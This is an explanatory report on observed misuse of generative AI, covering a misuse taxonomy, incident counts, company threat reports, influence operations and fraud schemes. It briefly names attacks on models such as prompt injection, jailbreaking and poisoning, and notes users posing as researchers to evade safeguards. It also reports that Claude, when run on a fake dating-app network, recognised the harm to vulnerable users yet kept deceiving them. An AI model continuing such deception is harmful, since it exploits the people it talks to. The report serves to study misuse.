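# Documented misuse of generative AI: what researchers and AI companies have observed

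## How misuse is observed: press reports and company records

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, sound, video or computer code on request. It became widely available to the public in late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and people soon used it for propaganda, fraud and hacking. Evidence of this misuse comes from press reports and company records. Journalists report the cases they learn of, and researchers collect and sort these reports. Companies that run AI models search their own services for abuse, close the accounts they catch and publish some of the cases. OpenAI has published such cases in threat reports since 2024, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, has done so since 2025.

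*Generative AI Misuse* (Marchal, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines misuse as the deliberate use of generative AI to help with, or carry out, actions that may cause harm. The team, from Google DeepMind and two other parts of Google, also counts deliberate attacks on the AI systems themselves. The definition excludes accidents, such as a chatbot inventing a medical fact when nobody set out to make it do so. Because it covers actions that "may" cause harm, it includes cases where no harm followed. It also includes some that broke no rule of the tool used, as when two activist groups recreated the voices of school shooting victims to lobby the US Congress on guns.

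The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written for governments by more than 100 independent experts, divides the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. In malicious use, someone intends the harm. A malfunction is a failure of the system or a loss of control over it. Systemic risks come from wide deployment across society, such as lower employment due to automation.

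### The first large count

Earlier research on malicious AI had relied on foresight exercises and hypothetical scenarios. Marchal and colleagues instead collected reported cases of misuse. They used a proprietary tool to scan millions of sources, including X, Reddit, blogs and news sites, for signs of abuse, and they searched manually by keyword for articles in reputable outlets. After removing duplicates and out-of-scope cases, they had 191 cases from January 2023 to March 2024. Two team members independently identified the tactics in each report, then discussed their disagreements until they reached consensus. Where the reporting allowed, the team also recorded who had acted, against whom and why, though they describe their reading of motives as an educated guess.

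The resulting taxonomy mainly distinguishes exploiting a model's capabilities from attacking the model itself. Ten tactics exploit capabilities, and half of those involve realistic depictions of people. Impersonation means acting as a real person in real time, as in the robocalls that used President Biden's voice in an apparent attempt to keep New Hampshire voters at home. A doctored still picture of a real person is "appropriated likeness", and an invented person with an online account is a sockpuppet. Non-consensual sexual imagery of adults and child sexual abuse material each have their own category because the harm is so distinctive and AI providers generally forbid such material whatever its purpose.

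Three more tactics depict things other than people: falsified evidence or events, counterfeits of a brand or style, and copies that infringe intellectual property. The remaining two tactics are ways of using the output, either by producing and spreading it in bulk or by tailoring it to a particular target.

The paper gives the number of tactics for attacking models as eight, but its text describes nine and its table lists nine. Prompt injection manipulates the text instructions given to a model, and it works because the model does not firmly separate its operator's instructions from a user's data. Jailbreaking removes a model's safety restrictions. Poisoning corrupts the data a model learns from, and extraction copies a proprietary model's parameters or design. The other five are adversarial inputs, model diversion, steganography, privacy compromise and theft of training data.

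Nearly nine in ten of the reported cases exploited the capabilities of generative AI. Impersonation was the most common tactic, mostly through cloned voices and faked video. Few cases required much technical skill. In one of the costliest, a finance worker paid out $25 million after a video call with fake colleagues, an old kind of scam that AI made more convincing.

Researchers looking for weaknesses carried out almost all the attacks on models. Marchal and colleagues found only two in the real world. One was Nightshade, a tool that lets artists invisibly alter their pictures to spoil any model trained on them without permission. The other was FreedomGPT, a chatbot that offered uncensored output. Neither looks much like crime or espionage, and Marchal and colleagues warn that jailbreaks and other attacks may happen often without publicity.

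Later company disclosures support that warning. Google (2026) reported "frequent model extraction attacks" by private companies around the world, although it had seen no direct attacks on leading models by the advanced hacking groups usually associated with states. In another report, Google described people who posed as students or researchers to get around a model's safety rules. The figure of two is best read as a count of what the press had noticed by early 2024.

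### Shares of what?

The most quoted numbers from the study are its shares by goal, which are 27% for opinion manipulation, 21% for profit and 18% for scams. These are shares of the 249 entries in the study's table. Each entry is a tactic used in pursuit of a goal, so a case with two tactics appears twice. The study's text describes the percentages as shares of reported cases, and *Researchers Develop Taxonomy of Generative AI Misuse From Real World Data* (Iyer, 2024) repeats that description.

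The 66 entries for opinion manipulation could represent anywhere from 20 to 66 of the 191 cases. If each entry came from a separate case, that goal would account for 35% of the cases, but a single case could have used several tactics and produced several entries. The minimum of 20 is the number of entries for impersonation, the most common tactic for this goal, and assumes that the coders counted a tactic at most once per case.

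| Goal | Entries in the table | Share of 249 entries | Possible number of cases | Possible share of 191 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion manipulation | 66 | 26.5% | 20 to 66 | 10% to 35% |
| Profit | 51 | 20.5% | 14 to 51 | 7% to 27% |
| Scams and fraud | 45 | 18.1% | 22 to 45 | 12% to 24% |

The ranges overlap, so the published table can't be used to tell whether more cases were attempts to sway opinion or to cheat people out of money. "Nearly nine in ten" has the same basis, since 219 of the 249 entries, or 88%, involve exploiting the tools' capabilities. In 37 entries, about 15%, the goal was research. Those are demonstrations by people testing what the tools could do, so they are a poor guide to what criminals did.

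The three entries for cyberattacks don't show that hackers had little use for AI in 2023, because press reports can easily miss a model's part in an attack. A cloned voice is newsworthy in itself, but malware carries no sign that a model helped to write it. The victim and the reporter see only an intrusion, and the model's part is recorded in a log that only the attacker and the AI company can read. Marchal and colleagues make a similar point about code that a model has disguised to slip past security filters, and they add that companies may keep such incidents private. Their keywords probably tilted the sample further away from hacking. The search terms for the technology included "deepfake", which by itself picks out faked faces and voices, while a hacking case had to match a general word such as "attack" or "malicious".

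### Has the pattern held?

The AI Incident Database, a public archive that accepts reports from anyone, provides the nearest thing to an update. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* sorts the database's incidents by type of risk. Malicious actors account for 35% of incidents across all years and 57% of those from 2025. Of the 426 incidents with malicious actors, 329 fall under fraud, scams and targeted manipulation. Tools for making images, voices and video were involved in about half of reported incidents, and very few of the recent malicious incidents count as cyberattacks.

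So faked faces and voices still dominate the reported cases. The apparent shift from politics to fraud is less certain. The tracker groups fraud with "targeted manipulation" and gives each incident a single label, while the Google team allowed several tactics per case. Some of the apparent shift could come from these differences in classification. The scarcity of cyberattacks in the tracker confirms very little, because the tracker draws on public reports and misses whatever they miss.

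A language model classifies the tracker's incidents, and there is still little evidence of how well it does so. For MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two expert reviewers classified ten incidents, and the project compared several models' classifications with the reviewers' consensus. The better models agreed with the consensus about as well as the reviewers had agreed with each other. With only ten incidents, though, one changed label moves a score by ten percentage points. A ratio as large as 329 to 97 can hold even if many incidents are misclassified, but small changes from year to year may not be reliable.

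Raw counts also depend on how much attention misuse gets. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) examined 296 deepfake incidents in the same database, covered by 1,114 media reports, from March 2017 to September 2025. The raw count surged in 2023, but adjusting for media attention and the number of available deepfake tools moved the turning point back to March 2022. The adjustment still relies on a stand-in for exposure, because no regulator counts how often people use these tools.

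The press covers some kinds of misuse more than others. Raza (2026) argues in *The Deepfakes We Missed* that one manipulated video of a head of state brings international coverage and policy hearings, while sexual images that teenagers make of their classmates surface mainly in periodic summaries. A count of cases also hides how many people each one hurt. Raza cites the South Korean school deepfakes of August 2024, which involved more than 500 schools and thousands of victims but can be a single entry in a database. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes child abuse imagery, assessed 13 AI-generated videos of such abuse in 2024 and 3,443 in 2025. The press-based counts gave no reason to expect such a large increase.

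Victims' complaints are another source of evidence, but they give only a rough measure of AI-enabled fraud. According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), about 4,400 investment-fraud complaints to the FBI in 2025 mentioned AI, with losses of $632 million. That count leaves out victims who didn't notice the AI. The FBI also placed about 62,000 complaints that year in a category of cryptocurrency fraud that it associates with synthetic media, though some of those frauds may not have involved AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly finds many documented cases of AI use in scams, blackmail and intimate imagery, but little systematic data on how common or severe such cases are.

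### What a company can see

An AI company can read what the offender typed, though it may never meet the victim. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page describes how the company investigates misuse. Leads come from automated detection tools, staff who enforce the company's rules, intelligence partners and public sources. Investigators then examine the activity to work out what the person was doing and how. Where the evidence allows, they also judge who is behind it. The company bans the accounts, uses the findings to improve its safeguards, including the classifiers that flag suspicious requests, and shares some of what it has learned with governments, other investigators and the public.

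Attribution is a judgement, and the wording of a threat report usually shows how firm it is. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes one espionage operation as "consistent with" public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group that Western agencies tie to Russian foreign intelligence. It bases this on a Russian-speaking operator, the choice of targets and the working methods, none of which identifies a particular person. The report also warns that skilled work is no longer a reliable sign of a well-funded state team, because a lone operator with a capable model can now produce it.

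Investigators can often see from company records which steps the person took, which the model took, and in what order. Press reports seldom include nearly as much detail. But company records soon become sparse once the work leaves the company's service. For instance, Anthropic recounts that intruders at an energy company claimed they could control the charging current of car chargers in customers' homes. Anthropic rightly reports this as a claim, because the log is evidence only that the intruders made it.

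Some kinds of misuse never appear in company logs. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on private hardware, where its developer cannot monitor its use or intervene. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that the safeguards on such models are easier to remove and that nobody can recall the models after release. Companies also cannot see activity on their rivals' services, so if an operation plans with one company's model and writes its posts with another's, each company sees only part of the operation. Google has seen threat actors, the people or groups behind malicious operations, turn to underground markets that sell AI tools for phishing and malware.

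Company records also miss users whom the company could in principle detect but has not caught. Some hide by using honest customers' access. In one of Anthropic's cases, an attacker used an AI access key stolen from a victim to run further attacks for roughly three weeks. Undetected misuse makes negative findings hard to interpret. Anthropic says that none of the misuse in its 2026 report involved its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, except for one case of illicit distillation (training a rival model on another model's output). The safeguards on those models may have kept offenders away, or offenders may have got through undetected, and the published cases are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

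### Published cases and the missing denominator

Companies publish only some of the misuse they find, which narrows the record further. Anthropic says the cases in its 2026 report "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones. This helps warn other defenders, but it doesn't produce a representative sample. If a company picks cases for novelty, each report will look more alarming than the last even if most misuse stays the same, because familiar kinds are left out. Successive reports can show that something new has become possible and that somebody has tried it, but not whether it has become common.

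A company that publishes a dozen cases of misuse could have a dozen offenders or many thousands. To calculate a rate of misuse, a reader would need the number of offending accounts the company found, its total number of accounts, and an estimate of how many offenders it missed. Martin (2026), in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, a news article for The Record, notes that Anthropic gives no broader figures on the scale of the misuse it detects.

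Martin does credit Anthropic with reporting in more depth than OpenAI does in comparable reports, and with publishing indicators of compromise. These are technical traces, such as the internet addresses an attacker used, that security teams can look for in their own networks. Outsiders can use them to check part of the company's account, which matters when the only source is a company with a commercial interest in how its safeguards look.

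Publication is also largely voluntary. Martin quotes David Agranovich, who founded Meta's threat-disruption team and now works at Google, on the headlines such reports attract. Agranovich argues that people know about these operations only because Anthropic investigated them, and that companies will stop sharing if nobody rewards or requires it. A company that doesn't look for misuse and publishes nothing appears to have none. In 2024, Marchal and colleagues suggested a partial remedy, a shared pool of anonymised incident data modelled on the one US aviation uses for safety reports.

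### Uplift

Even a complete list of cases would not show how much difference the AI made. This difference is usually called uplift, meaning how much more an actor achieves with AI than they would have without it. Anthropic looks for uplift in the speed, scale and depth of an operation. With AI, an intruder might break in sooner, reach more victims, or get further into each victim's systems.

Nobody observes what would have happened without AI, so its contribution is hard to measure. Suppose a fraud gang used to answer ten targets a day and now answers forty with a chatbot. If it also hired staff in the meantime, the chatbot accounts for only part of the increase. If translation software would have got it to thirty-five, the chatbot accounts for very little. Anthropic writes that several of the 2026 hacking campaigns it reported would have needed many skilled operators only a year earlier.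 This is an informed estimate of something that did not happen, made by people who study such campaigns for a living, and it may well be right.

Anthropic's own definition also conflates two quantities, the boost to an actor's capability and the additional harm, although one can increase without the other. A gang that sends four times as many messages but finds no new victims has become much faster without doing more harm. In the company's logs, it may look just like a gang that has quadrupled its income.

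## Influence operations: what the AI wrote and who saw it

An influence operation is a coordinated attempt to sway opinion while hiding who is behind it. Opinion manipulation was the most common goal in Google DeepMind's table of reported cases, but the table lists attempts, and a model can write thousands of posts that nobody reads. OpenAI judges how far an operation got using the Breakout Scale, which the investigator Ben Nimmo devised for the Brookings Institution in 2020, before he joined OpenAI.

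The scale has six categories. A Category 1 operation stays on one platform and reaches no audience beyond its own accounts and their immediate community. A Category 2 operation either posts on several platforms with little sign that real people share the material, or spreads beyond that initial audience on only one platform. In Category 3, real communities on several platforms pick up the material. In Category 4, it spreads beyond social media to mainstream news outlets. In Category 5, politicians, celebrities or other prominent people amplify it. A Category 6 operation leads to a policy response or some other concrete action, or calls for violence.

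The scale tracks where content travelled. It doesn't count readers or measure whether anyone changed their mind, so one article on a small regional news site can get a higher rating than a post with 150,000 views. Ratings can also rest on weak evidence. In October 2024 OpenAI put an operation known as "Stop News" in Category 3, largely because it seemed to have partnerships with British websites. OpenAI (2025) later acknowledged that researchers, including VIGINUM, the French agency that tracks foreign digital interference, had shown that the partnerships were probably fictional.

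### One prompt, six accounts

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) contains an unusually direct comparison of audiences for AI-written posts. The company had banned ChatGPT accounts linked to Rybar, a pro-Russian network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers. The users mostly wrote prompts in Russian and asked for posts in Russian, English and Spanish. Some of the output appeared under Rybar's name, and some on X and Telegram accounts with no declared link to it. OpenAI named the operation "Fish Food".

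In one case, a prompt produced seven tweets, and investigators found six of them, each on a different X account. The most viewed had over 150,000 views, on an account with more than 600,000 followers. The least viewed had 57 views, on an account with 827 followers. OpenAI concludes that follower count probably mattered more than whether a model wrote the text.

That is plausible, but the batch is far from a controlled experiment. ChatGPT wrote all six tweets, so AI authorship can't explain why one did better than another, and the batch can't show whether human-written tweets would have done better or worse. The wording differed from tweet to tweet, and the operators may have given the best one to the biggest account. Follower count can't fully explain the difference in views either, since the larger account had about 725 times as many followers but more than 2,600 times as many views. A proper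 test would assign texts to accounts at random, include some human-written ones, and use many batches.

Follower counts can also mislead. In an operation called "Vague Focus", OpenAI found an X account with 17,000 followers that had been created in 2014 under another name, used for three days and then left silent until mid-2024. This pattern is typical of hijacked accounts, and people who followed an account before it was hijacked did not choose to follow the operation.

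The "Stop News" videos ran on a single TikTok channel with about 1,900 followers, yet OpenAI recorded between 87 and 63,300 views per video. TikTok recommends videos to people who don't follow the account, so the topic, the editing and luck can have more effect on views. An established audience seems to help a great deal on X, and perhaps less on platforms where an algorithm selects who sees a video.

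"Fish Food" reached the top of Category 3 because its posts spread widely across social media, but OpenAI saw no mainstream outlet repeat them. One user also had ChatGPT edit or translate proposals for interference campaigns in Africa. The most ambitious had an estimated budget of up to $600,000 a year. Investigators found no activity on the ground that matched the proposals.

### What a refusal prevents

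The same report describes a campaign that ChatGPT refused to help plan. In mid-October 2025, a user whom OpenAI links to Chinese law enforcement asked for help discrediting the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who became prime minister soon afterwards. Takaichi had criticised human rights conditions in Inner Mongolia. The user already had a six-part outline, which included negative comments about Takaichi, complaints to politicians from fake foreign residents, and posts to stir up anger over US tariffs. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, the user returned and asked ChatGPT to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, with five of the six parts still included.

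The investigators searched for a hashtag mentioned in the status report, meaning "right-wing symbiont", and found it on X, Blogspot and the Japanese art site Pixiv, next to memes that fitted the plan but did not appear to come from OpenAI's models. Almost nobody had seen the posts. The YouTube videos had four views at most, tweets typically had no engagement, and the most popular meme on Pixiv had 108 views. Some posts had probably disappeared by then, since the user reported that platforms removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts in the first few days.

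When ChatGPT refused to help, the user still had a plan and other tools. The user's reports describe teams running open-weight models such as DeepSeek and Qwen on their own machines. The campaign's tiny audience isn't good evidence that the refusal worked, because platforms were deleting the accounts and a better plan would not have supplied followers. Nobody knows how the campaign would have gone with ChatGPT's help.

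The user's account also stayed open after the refusal. The hashtag came from the later request, so OpenAI's investigators might never have found the campaign if the company had closed the account in mid-October. But the user could still bring ChatGPT the paperwork of an operation it had refused to plan.

When one company closes an actor's account, the actor can move to another company's AI. OpenAI disrupted an operation called "A2Z" in 2024, and its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) links the same actor to an operation that Anthropic exposed the following year. OpenAI says Anthropic's detailed reporting made the connection possible.

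View counts are a poor measure of the Chinese user's other work, which the user called "cyber special operations". Much of it was harassment of dissidents, and a threat can work even if only its target sees it. The user described a fake obituary and gravestone photographs for the activist Jie Lijian, and Voice of America's Chinese service had reported a hoax of this kind in 2023. The user also claimed that operators had posed as US immigration officials to warn a dissident that their public statements were illegal. OpenAI could not confirm every claim. In one update, the user counted more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms, of which fewer than 150 got over 300 shares or comments. That is very little engagement for a persuasion campaign, but the user's reports also mention dissidents who posted less or gave up under the pressure.

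### "Dark Clark" and the Category 5 rating

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) describes a Russian campaign in Latin America that the company named "Dark Clark" and placed in Category 5, the highest rating in this group of cases and a first for OpenAI's reports. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior. In most cases OpenAI did not see them create campaign material with it. Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) mentions exceptions, including fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, some of which circulated online.

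People did much of the rest of the work. The operators appear to have controlled the Social Research Center through an invented woman, "Mia Clark". The centre presented itself as a research platform on the Indian diaspora in Latin America and the region's relations with India. Its local employees seem not to have known they were working for a Russian operation, and Antoniuk reports that much of what the centre published was their own original research.

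The rating is probably based mostly on events such as a hoax in Peru. The operators claimed that in May 2026 they emailed schools from a fake address, posing as Lima's regional education directorate. The email told schools to hold events about Ukraine that referred to Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist widely reviled in Poland. Bot Mutiny cites OpenAI's finding that matching stories appeared in the Peruvian and Polish press, some with a reaction from a Polish member of the European Parliament. Press coverage indicates Category 4, and a politician's reaction would fit Category 5. Other false claims by the operation spread widely enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials.

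Outsiders can look up the news stories, the politician's reaction and the denials, but it is harder to establish how much of this the operators caused. The account of the email comes from the operators' own reports, and OpenAI warns that they also took credit for events they had nothing to do with. They had good reason to exaggerate because they were writing to a superior. The published accounts describe influencing politics in Argentina and Bolivia as an aim and report no measured effect. If the operators turned out to have borrowed someone else's hoax, the rating might need correcting, as it did for "Stop News".

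The internal reports still helped investigators, because they gave information about campaigns that nobody had previously attributed to Russia, as Huo (2026) notes in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*. OpenAI named no actor, but it saw signs of a link to an organisation known as Politology or La Compania. That organisation is reportedly a successor to the influence operations of the late Yevgeny Prigozhin, who ran the Wagner mercenary group. Lautman (2026), in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network*, adds that Russia's foreign intelligence service has reportedly taken over Prigozhin's former network.

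### Does AI add volume but not reach?

OpenAI published its first five influence cases in May 2024, and none rated above Category 2, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops*. This encouraged the view that AI adds volume but not reach. Josh Goldstein, a researcher at Georgetown University, warned in GZERO Media's *Generative influence* against reading too much into OpenAI's single report. Later ratings have been higher, but the operations that received them did not rely on more AI-written text.

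| Operation | Main use of ChatGPT | Main route to an audience | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Bogus Bylines" comments (Iran) | Batches of short comments | Social media accounts | 2 |
| International Burke Institute (Russia) | Promotional posts | Social media and Telegram channels | Low 3 |
| "Fish Food" (Russia) | Posts and comments | X and Telegram accounts, some very large | High 3 |
| "Trolling Stone" (several countries) | Articles and comments | Regional news sites in Argentina | Low 4 |
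| "No Bell" (Russia) | Long articles and posts | African news sites | Low 4 |
| "Bogus Bylines" articles (Iran) | Edited articles and pitches to editors | Small and medium-sized news outlets | 4 |
| "Dark Clark" (Russia) | Reports to a superior | Press coverage of hoaxes | 5 |

"Bogus Bylines" comes closest to a fair comparison, because the same operators used the same model for both articles and social media comments. They used it to polish long articles about the conflict between the US and Iran, which they pitched to editors under seven invented names. Antoniuk reports that nearly 100 articles appeared across roughly a dozen outlets, one of which had almost 2 million Facebook followers. The operators also used the model to generate batches of social media comments, which drew few likes, views or replies.

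OpenAI sees the same pattern across the 30 operations it has exposed. According to Bot Mutiny, operations that get content into real media outlets tend to reach further than those that rely on fake accounts. If "further" means a higher Breakout category, this is partly true by definition, because a placement in the mainstream media qualifies an operation for Category 4. "Trolling Stone" defended Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader under arrest in Argentina. Its Facebook pages typically had a few hundred followers, and its posts got single-digit engagement. It still rated higher than "Fish Food" because some regional news sites ran its articles. OpenAI does not say how many people read them.

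AI may have extended the reach of the Iranian articles by helping them get published. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that AI gave the articles language authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish. But some of these outlets were easy to publish in. One of the Iranian personas posted in the community section of Daily Kos, a US political site whose staff do not review such posts before publication.

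Many of the articles in the "No Bell" operation appeared under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, who supposedly had a PhD from the University of Bergen. OpenAI found 53 articles with that byline but no credible evidence that Godsin exists, and the author's photograph matched that of a law student in St Petersburg. Someone garbled one of the operation's articles by removing its dashes, apparently to hide that AI wrote it, and a Ghanaian news site published the garbled version.

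Other operators have built credibility with very little AI. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) examines the International Burke Institute, a self-described expert community whose "sovereignty index" presented Russia favourably. ChatGPT wrote social media posts promoting the institute, but not the articles on its website. Of 36 articles that OpenAI sampled, 34 were copied from elsewhere on the internet, some under the wrong author's name. The institute's roster included at least three current or former experts of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank. The Council's *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* reports that none of them had ever heard of the institute.

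Two of Anthropic's September 2026 cases can be used to test the claim as it applies to labour. A platform for a Malaysian election had about 1,000 fake accounts and got no further than Category 2, which fits the claim. The second case fits less well, because one man in Bangladesh reached Category 3 with a fake-news pipeline in which AI replaced staff. By contrast, the Chinese user claimed that a single province had 300 people working on influence operations. All of the pipeline's reach would count as uplift if the man in Bangladesh could not have hired anyone, since it would not have existed without AI, but if he could have found a few cheap writers, AI mainly saved him their wages.

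The claim therefore holds for the posts themselves. Across these cases, more text did not bring more readers, and operations found audiences through large accounts, willing editors or a good hoax. The claim is wrong if it means AI can't increase reach at all, because one person can use a model to run an operation that used to need a team, and some of those operations will find an audience. How often this happens is unclear because the published cases are not a representative sample.

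### When the target is OpenAI

OpenAI investigates these operations, rates them and decides which to publish, and in one case it was also a target. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (OpenAI, June 2026) covers two clusters of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China. One generated comments and images claiming that AI data centres were raising household electricity bills. The other criticised US tariffs and technology policy, and had ties to X accounts that accused ChatGPT of exposing their data.

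OpenAI needs data centres and has an interest in how the public sees them. The report calls such infrastructure a foundation of US technological leadership and describes OpenAI's own product as "democratic AI". A reader could easily conclude that complaints about data centres are Chinese propaganda, even though the posts linked to genuine news stories about electricity prices. The company also calls the claims of a data leak "entirely false", but it holds most of the evidence itself.

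The report's findings on impact are much more modest than its framing. OpenAI puts the activity in Category 1, the lowest on the scale, and reports that most posts drew little or no visible engagement. It found no evidence of meaningful breakout, and acknowledges that the debate is legitimate and that the operators were exploiting concerns people already had. The report is reasonable evidence that somebody in China tried out these messages, but it doesn't support the idea that Chinese accounts created American opposition to data centres.

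## Fraud: romance scams, fake lawyers and false job applicants

Money lost to fraud is easier to count than opinions changed by propaganda, but AI companies seldom see the payments. OpenAI divides the scams it finds into three stages. The scammer contacts a stranger (the "ping"), stirs up a strong emotion such as desire or panic (the "zing"), and asks for money (the "sting").

### "Date Bait"

OpenAI's February 2026 report applies these stages to "Date Bait", a scam targeting Indonesian men that was very likely run from Cambodia. The scam combined a romance scam with a "task" scam, in which victims pay to unlock imaginary rewards for trivial tasks. The operators had ordinary ChatGPT accounts and also paid for direct access to OpenAI's models, which let them build their own chatbot.

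Staff used ChatGPT to write advertisements for "Klub Romantis", a supposed high-end dating and escort service, and paid to run them on social media. They aimed the ads at men with expensive tastes, using keywords such as "golf" and "yachts". The ads linked to the chatbot, which posed as a flirtatious receptionist, offered a menu of women and relationships, and directed the men to Telegram. OpenAI thinks the targeted ads were a major reason people engaged.

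On Telegram, staff using ChatGPT shared the receptionist's role with automated replies. The messages became more romantic and explicit, and the scammers offered the man a place on a fake dating platform, where AI-generated announcements congratulated invented customers on their prizes. A staff member acting as a "mentor" then took over, using ChatGPT to write and translate messages that pressed the man to complete increasingly expensive "missions", such as buying a VIP card, supporting a "chosen girl" in a competition or paying a hotel deposit.

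The staff invented fees to get the last and largest payment, which they called the "kill". In one letter, which a scammer shared with ChatGPT, they demanded 20.5 million rupiah to correct a fictitious data error. That is about $1,200 at roughly 16,800 rupiah to the dollar, although OpenAI's caption gives $12,000. Once a victim had sent all he could, the staff apparently blocked him.

The scammers also used ChatGPT for office work. It translated between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking workers, helped with the website and the accounts, and wrote daily reports that listed each victim, the staff assigned to him and an estimate of what he could still pay. Some users identified themselves as scam workers, for instance by giving their occupation as "scammer" when they asked for tax advice.

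OpenAI infers from the scammers' inputs that the network was probably defrauding hundreds of victims a month and may have taken thousands of dollars a day, though it could not verify the takings. The two estimates are compatible. With 300 victims a month and $3,000 a day, the average loss would be about $300 per victim, which is plausible if most men paid for a few missions and then stopped. But the "kill" values in the daily reports are forecasts, and staff had a reason to be optimistic because supervisors were tracking their performance.

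### Old scams, better English

The same OpenAI report covers "False Witness", another scam that very likely came from Cambodia and that targeted people who had already lost money to fraud. The operators invented at least six law firms that offered to recover the losses, and they impersonated real lawyers and the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, where Americans report online fraud. They promised to charge nothing until the victim had the money back, then demanded deposits or a 15% "service fee" before releasing it.

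The scammers most often used ChatGPT to translate messages, sometimes asking for "American English" or a lawyer's style. They also used it to make fake bar association cards and to write confidentiality agreements meant to discourage victims from seeking outside help.

The FBI and at least one impersonated law firm issued public warnings about this scam, so the evidence for it goes beyond chat logs. The evidence of how much the scammers took comes only from those logs, where their messages suggest that individual victims lost thousands of dollars. OpenAI could not confirm those losses. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) records 10,516 complaints about recovery scams of all kinds, with losses of $1.4 billion, but that sum may include what victims lost in the original fraud.

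Most of the scams in OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) also fitted AI into existing methods. One network invited targets to a WhatsApp group where half a dozen accounts appeared to be discussing investments. The scammers had translated the whole conversation from Chinese in one block, including the lines for the "investment expert" and the doubters. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a Cambodian network that ran romance, investment, gambling and police impersonation scams at the same time. Its users also kept records of workers' debts and disciplinary fines, and some conversations mentioned detention and escape attempts, so some of the people typing may have been victims too.

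Interviews with scam workers support this picture. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues spoke to 145 insiders from scam operations in Southeast Asia, many of them trafficking survivors. The team began asking about AI in late 2024, and all 34 people interviewed after that reported using ChatGPT daily, mainly to polish text, translate and draft replies. None described a model running a whole scam. Insiders said forced labour was still cheaper than paying for automated access to a model. The team found many interviewees through charities and survivor networks, so the sample isn't random, but it is independent of the AI companies.

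OpenAI estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers use it to run them. That ratio depends on how much scamming OpenAI can recognise. Romance scams can be hard to recognise because the conversations look like friendship before anyone mentions money. When Gressel and colleagues tested three popular content filters, including OpenAI's, on romance scam conversations, the filters flagged none of them.

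### Replacing skills and staff

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes North Korean workers who used Claude to get and keep remote technology jobs under false identities. They had it invent work histories, tailor CVs, prepare them for interviews and help during coding tests. About 80% of their use was consistent with already having a job, and 61% of the activity was building the visible parts of websites and apps.

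Anthropic concludes that these workers could not write code, fix errors or communicate professionally without Claude. Usage logs can't quite prove this, because skilled programmers also give routine work to a model. But the report's simulated examples of the workers' prompts include questions about how to use Outlook and what a smiley face means, which are basic enough to make Anthropic's conclusion convincing for at least some of the workers.

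North Korea used to train such workers for years at elite universities, which limited how many it could send out. If Claude removed that limit, it helped the scheme a great deal, but Anthropic doesn't count the additional jobs. It cites an FBI estimate that the whole scheme, including the parts that don't depend on AI, earns hundreds of millions of dollars a year. North Korea may also have had other ways around a shortage of skills. In a similar case from June 2025, OpenAI found core operators who seemed to be using contractors for job application tasks, though the contractors used ChatGPT too.

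Employers' losses are also hard to define, because the employers received work for the wages they paid. The harm is partly that those wages fund a sanctioned weapons programme and partly that impostors gain access to company networks.

In September 2026, Anthropic reported on a network of fake dating apps in which Claude mostly did work that staff would otherwise have done. A China-based studio used Claude to build more than 20 apps and pose as most of the people on them, while advertising the service as fully human. In two weeks of April 2026, over 4,700 AI personas talked to at least 25,000 people. Claude handled about 2.36 million messages, an average of up to 94 per user. Users bought coins to keep chatting.

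About one in four profiles belonged to a real person, whom the studio paid to do what Claude could not, such as appear on a live video call. Other companies' models edited the profile pictures and suggested replies for these workers. The studio's instructions to Claude resembled those for an ordinary companion chatbot, and no single exchange revealed the payments or the deception. In a few of the conversations that Anthropic sampled, including some in which users disclosed serious illness, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character.

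Anthropic could count the conversations in its own records, so its figure for the number of people reached is much more reliable than the one in "Date Bait". Anthropic doesn't say how many of those people paid, or how much.

A model might also be better than a person at winning trust. Gressel and colleagues had 22 volunteers chat for a week with two partners, a human and a model posing as one. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The model succeeded with 46% of volunteers and the humans with 18%, a difference of about six people. But the two partners recommended different apps for different reasons, and the humans had six hours of training, far less practice than a real scammer gets. Installing an app is also a much smaller commitment than handing over savings.

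### The $25 million video call

The best-documented large loss came from a faked video conference. In January 2024 a Hong Kong employee of Arup, a British engineering company, received a message that appeared to come from the chief financial officer, inviting them to a video conference about confidential transactions. Construction Management reported that, according to police, the people on the call looked and sounded like colleagues but were fakes made from past video conferences. The employee made 15 transfers to five local bank accounts and discovered the fraud only after speaking to head office.

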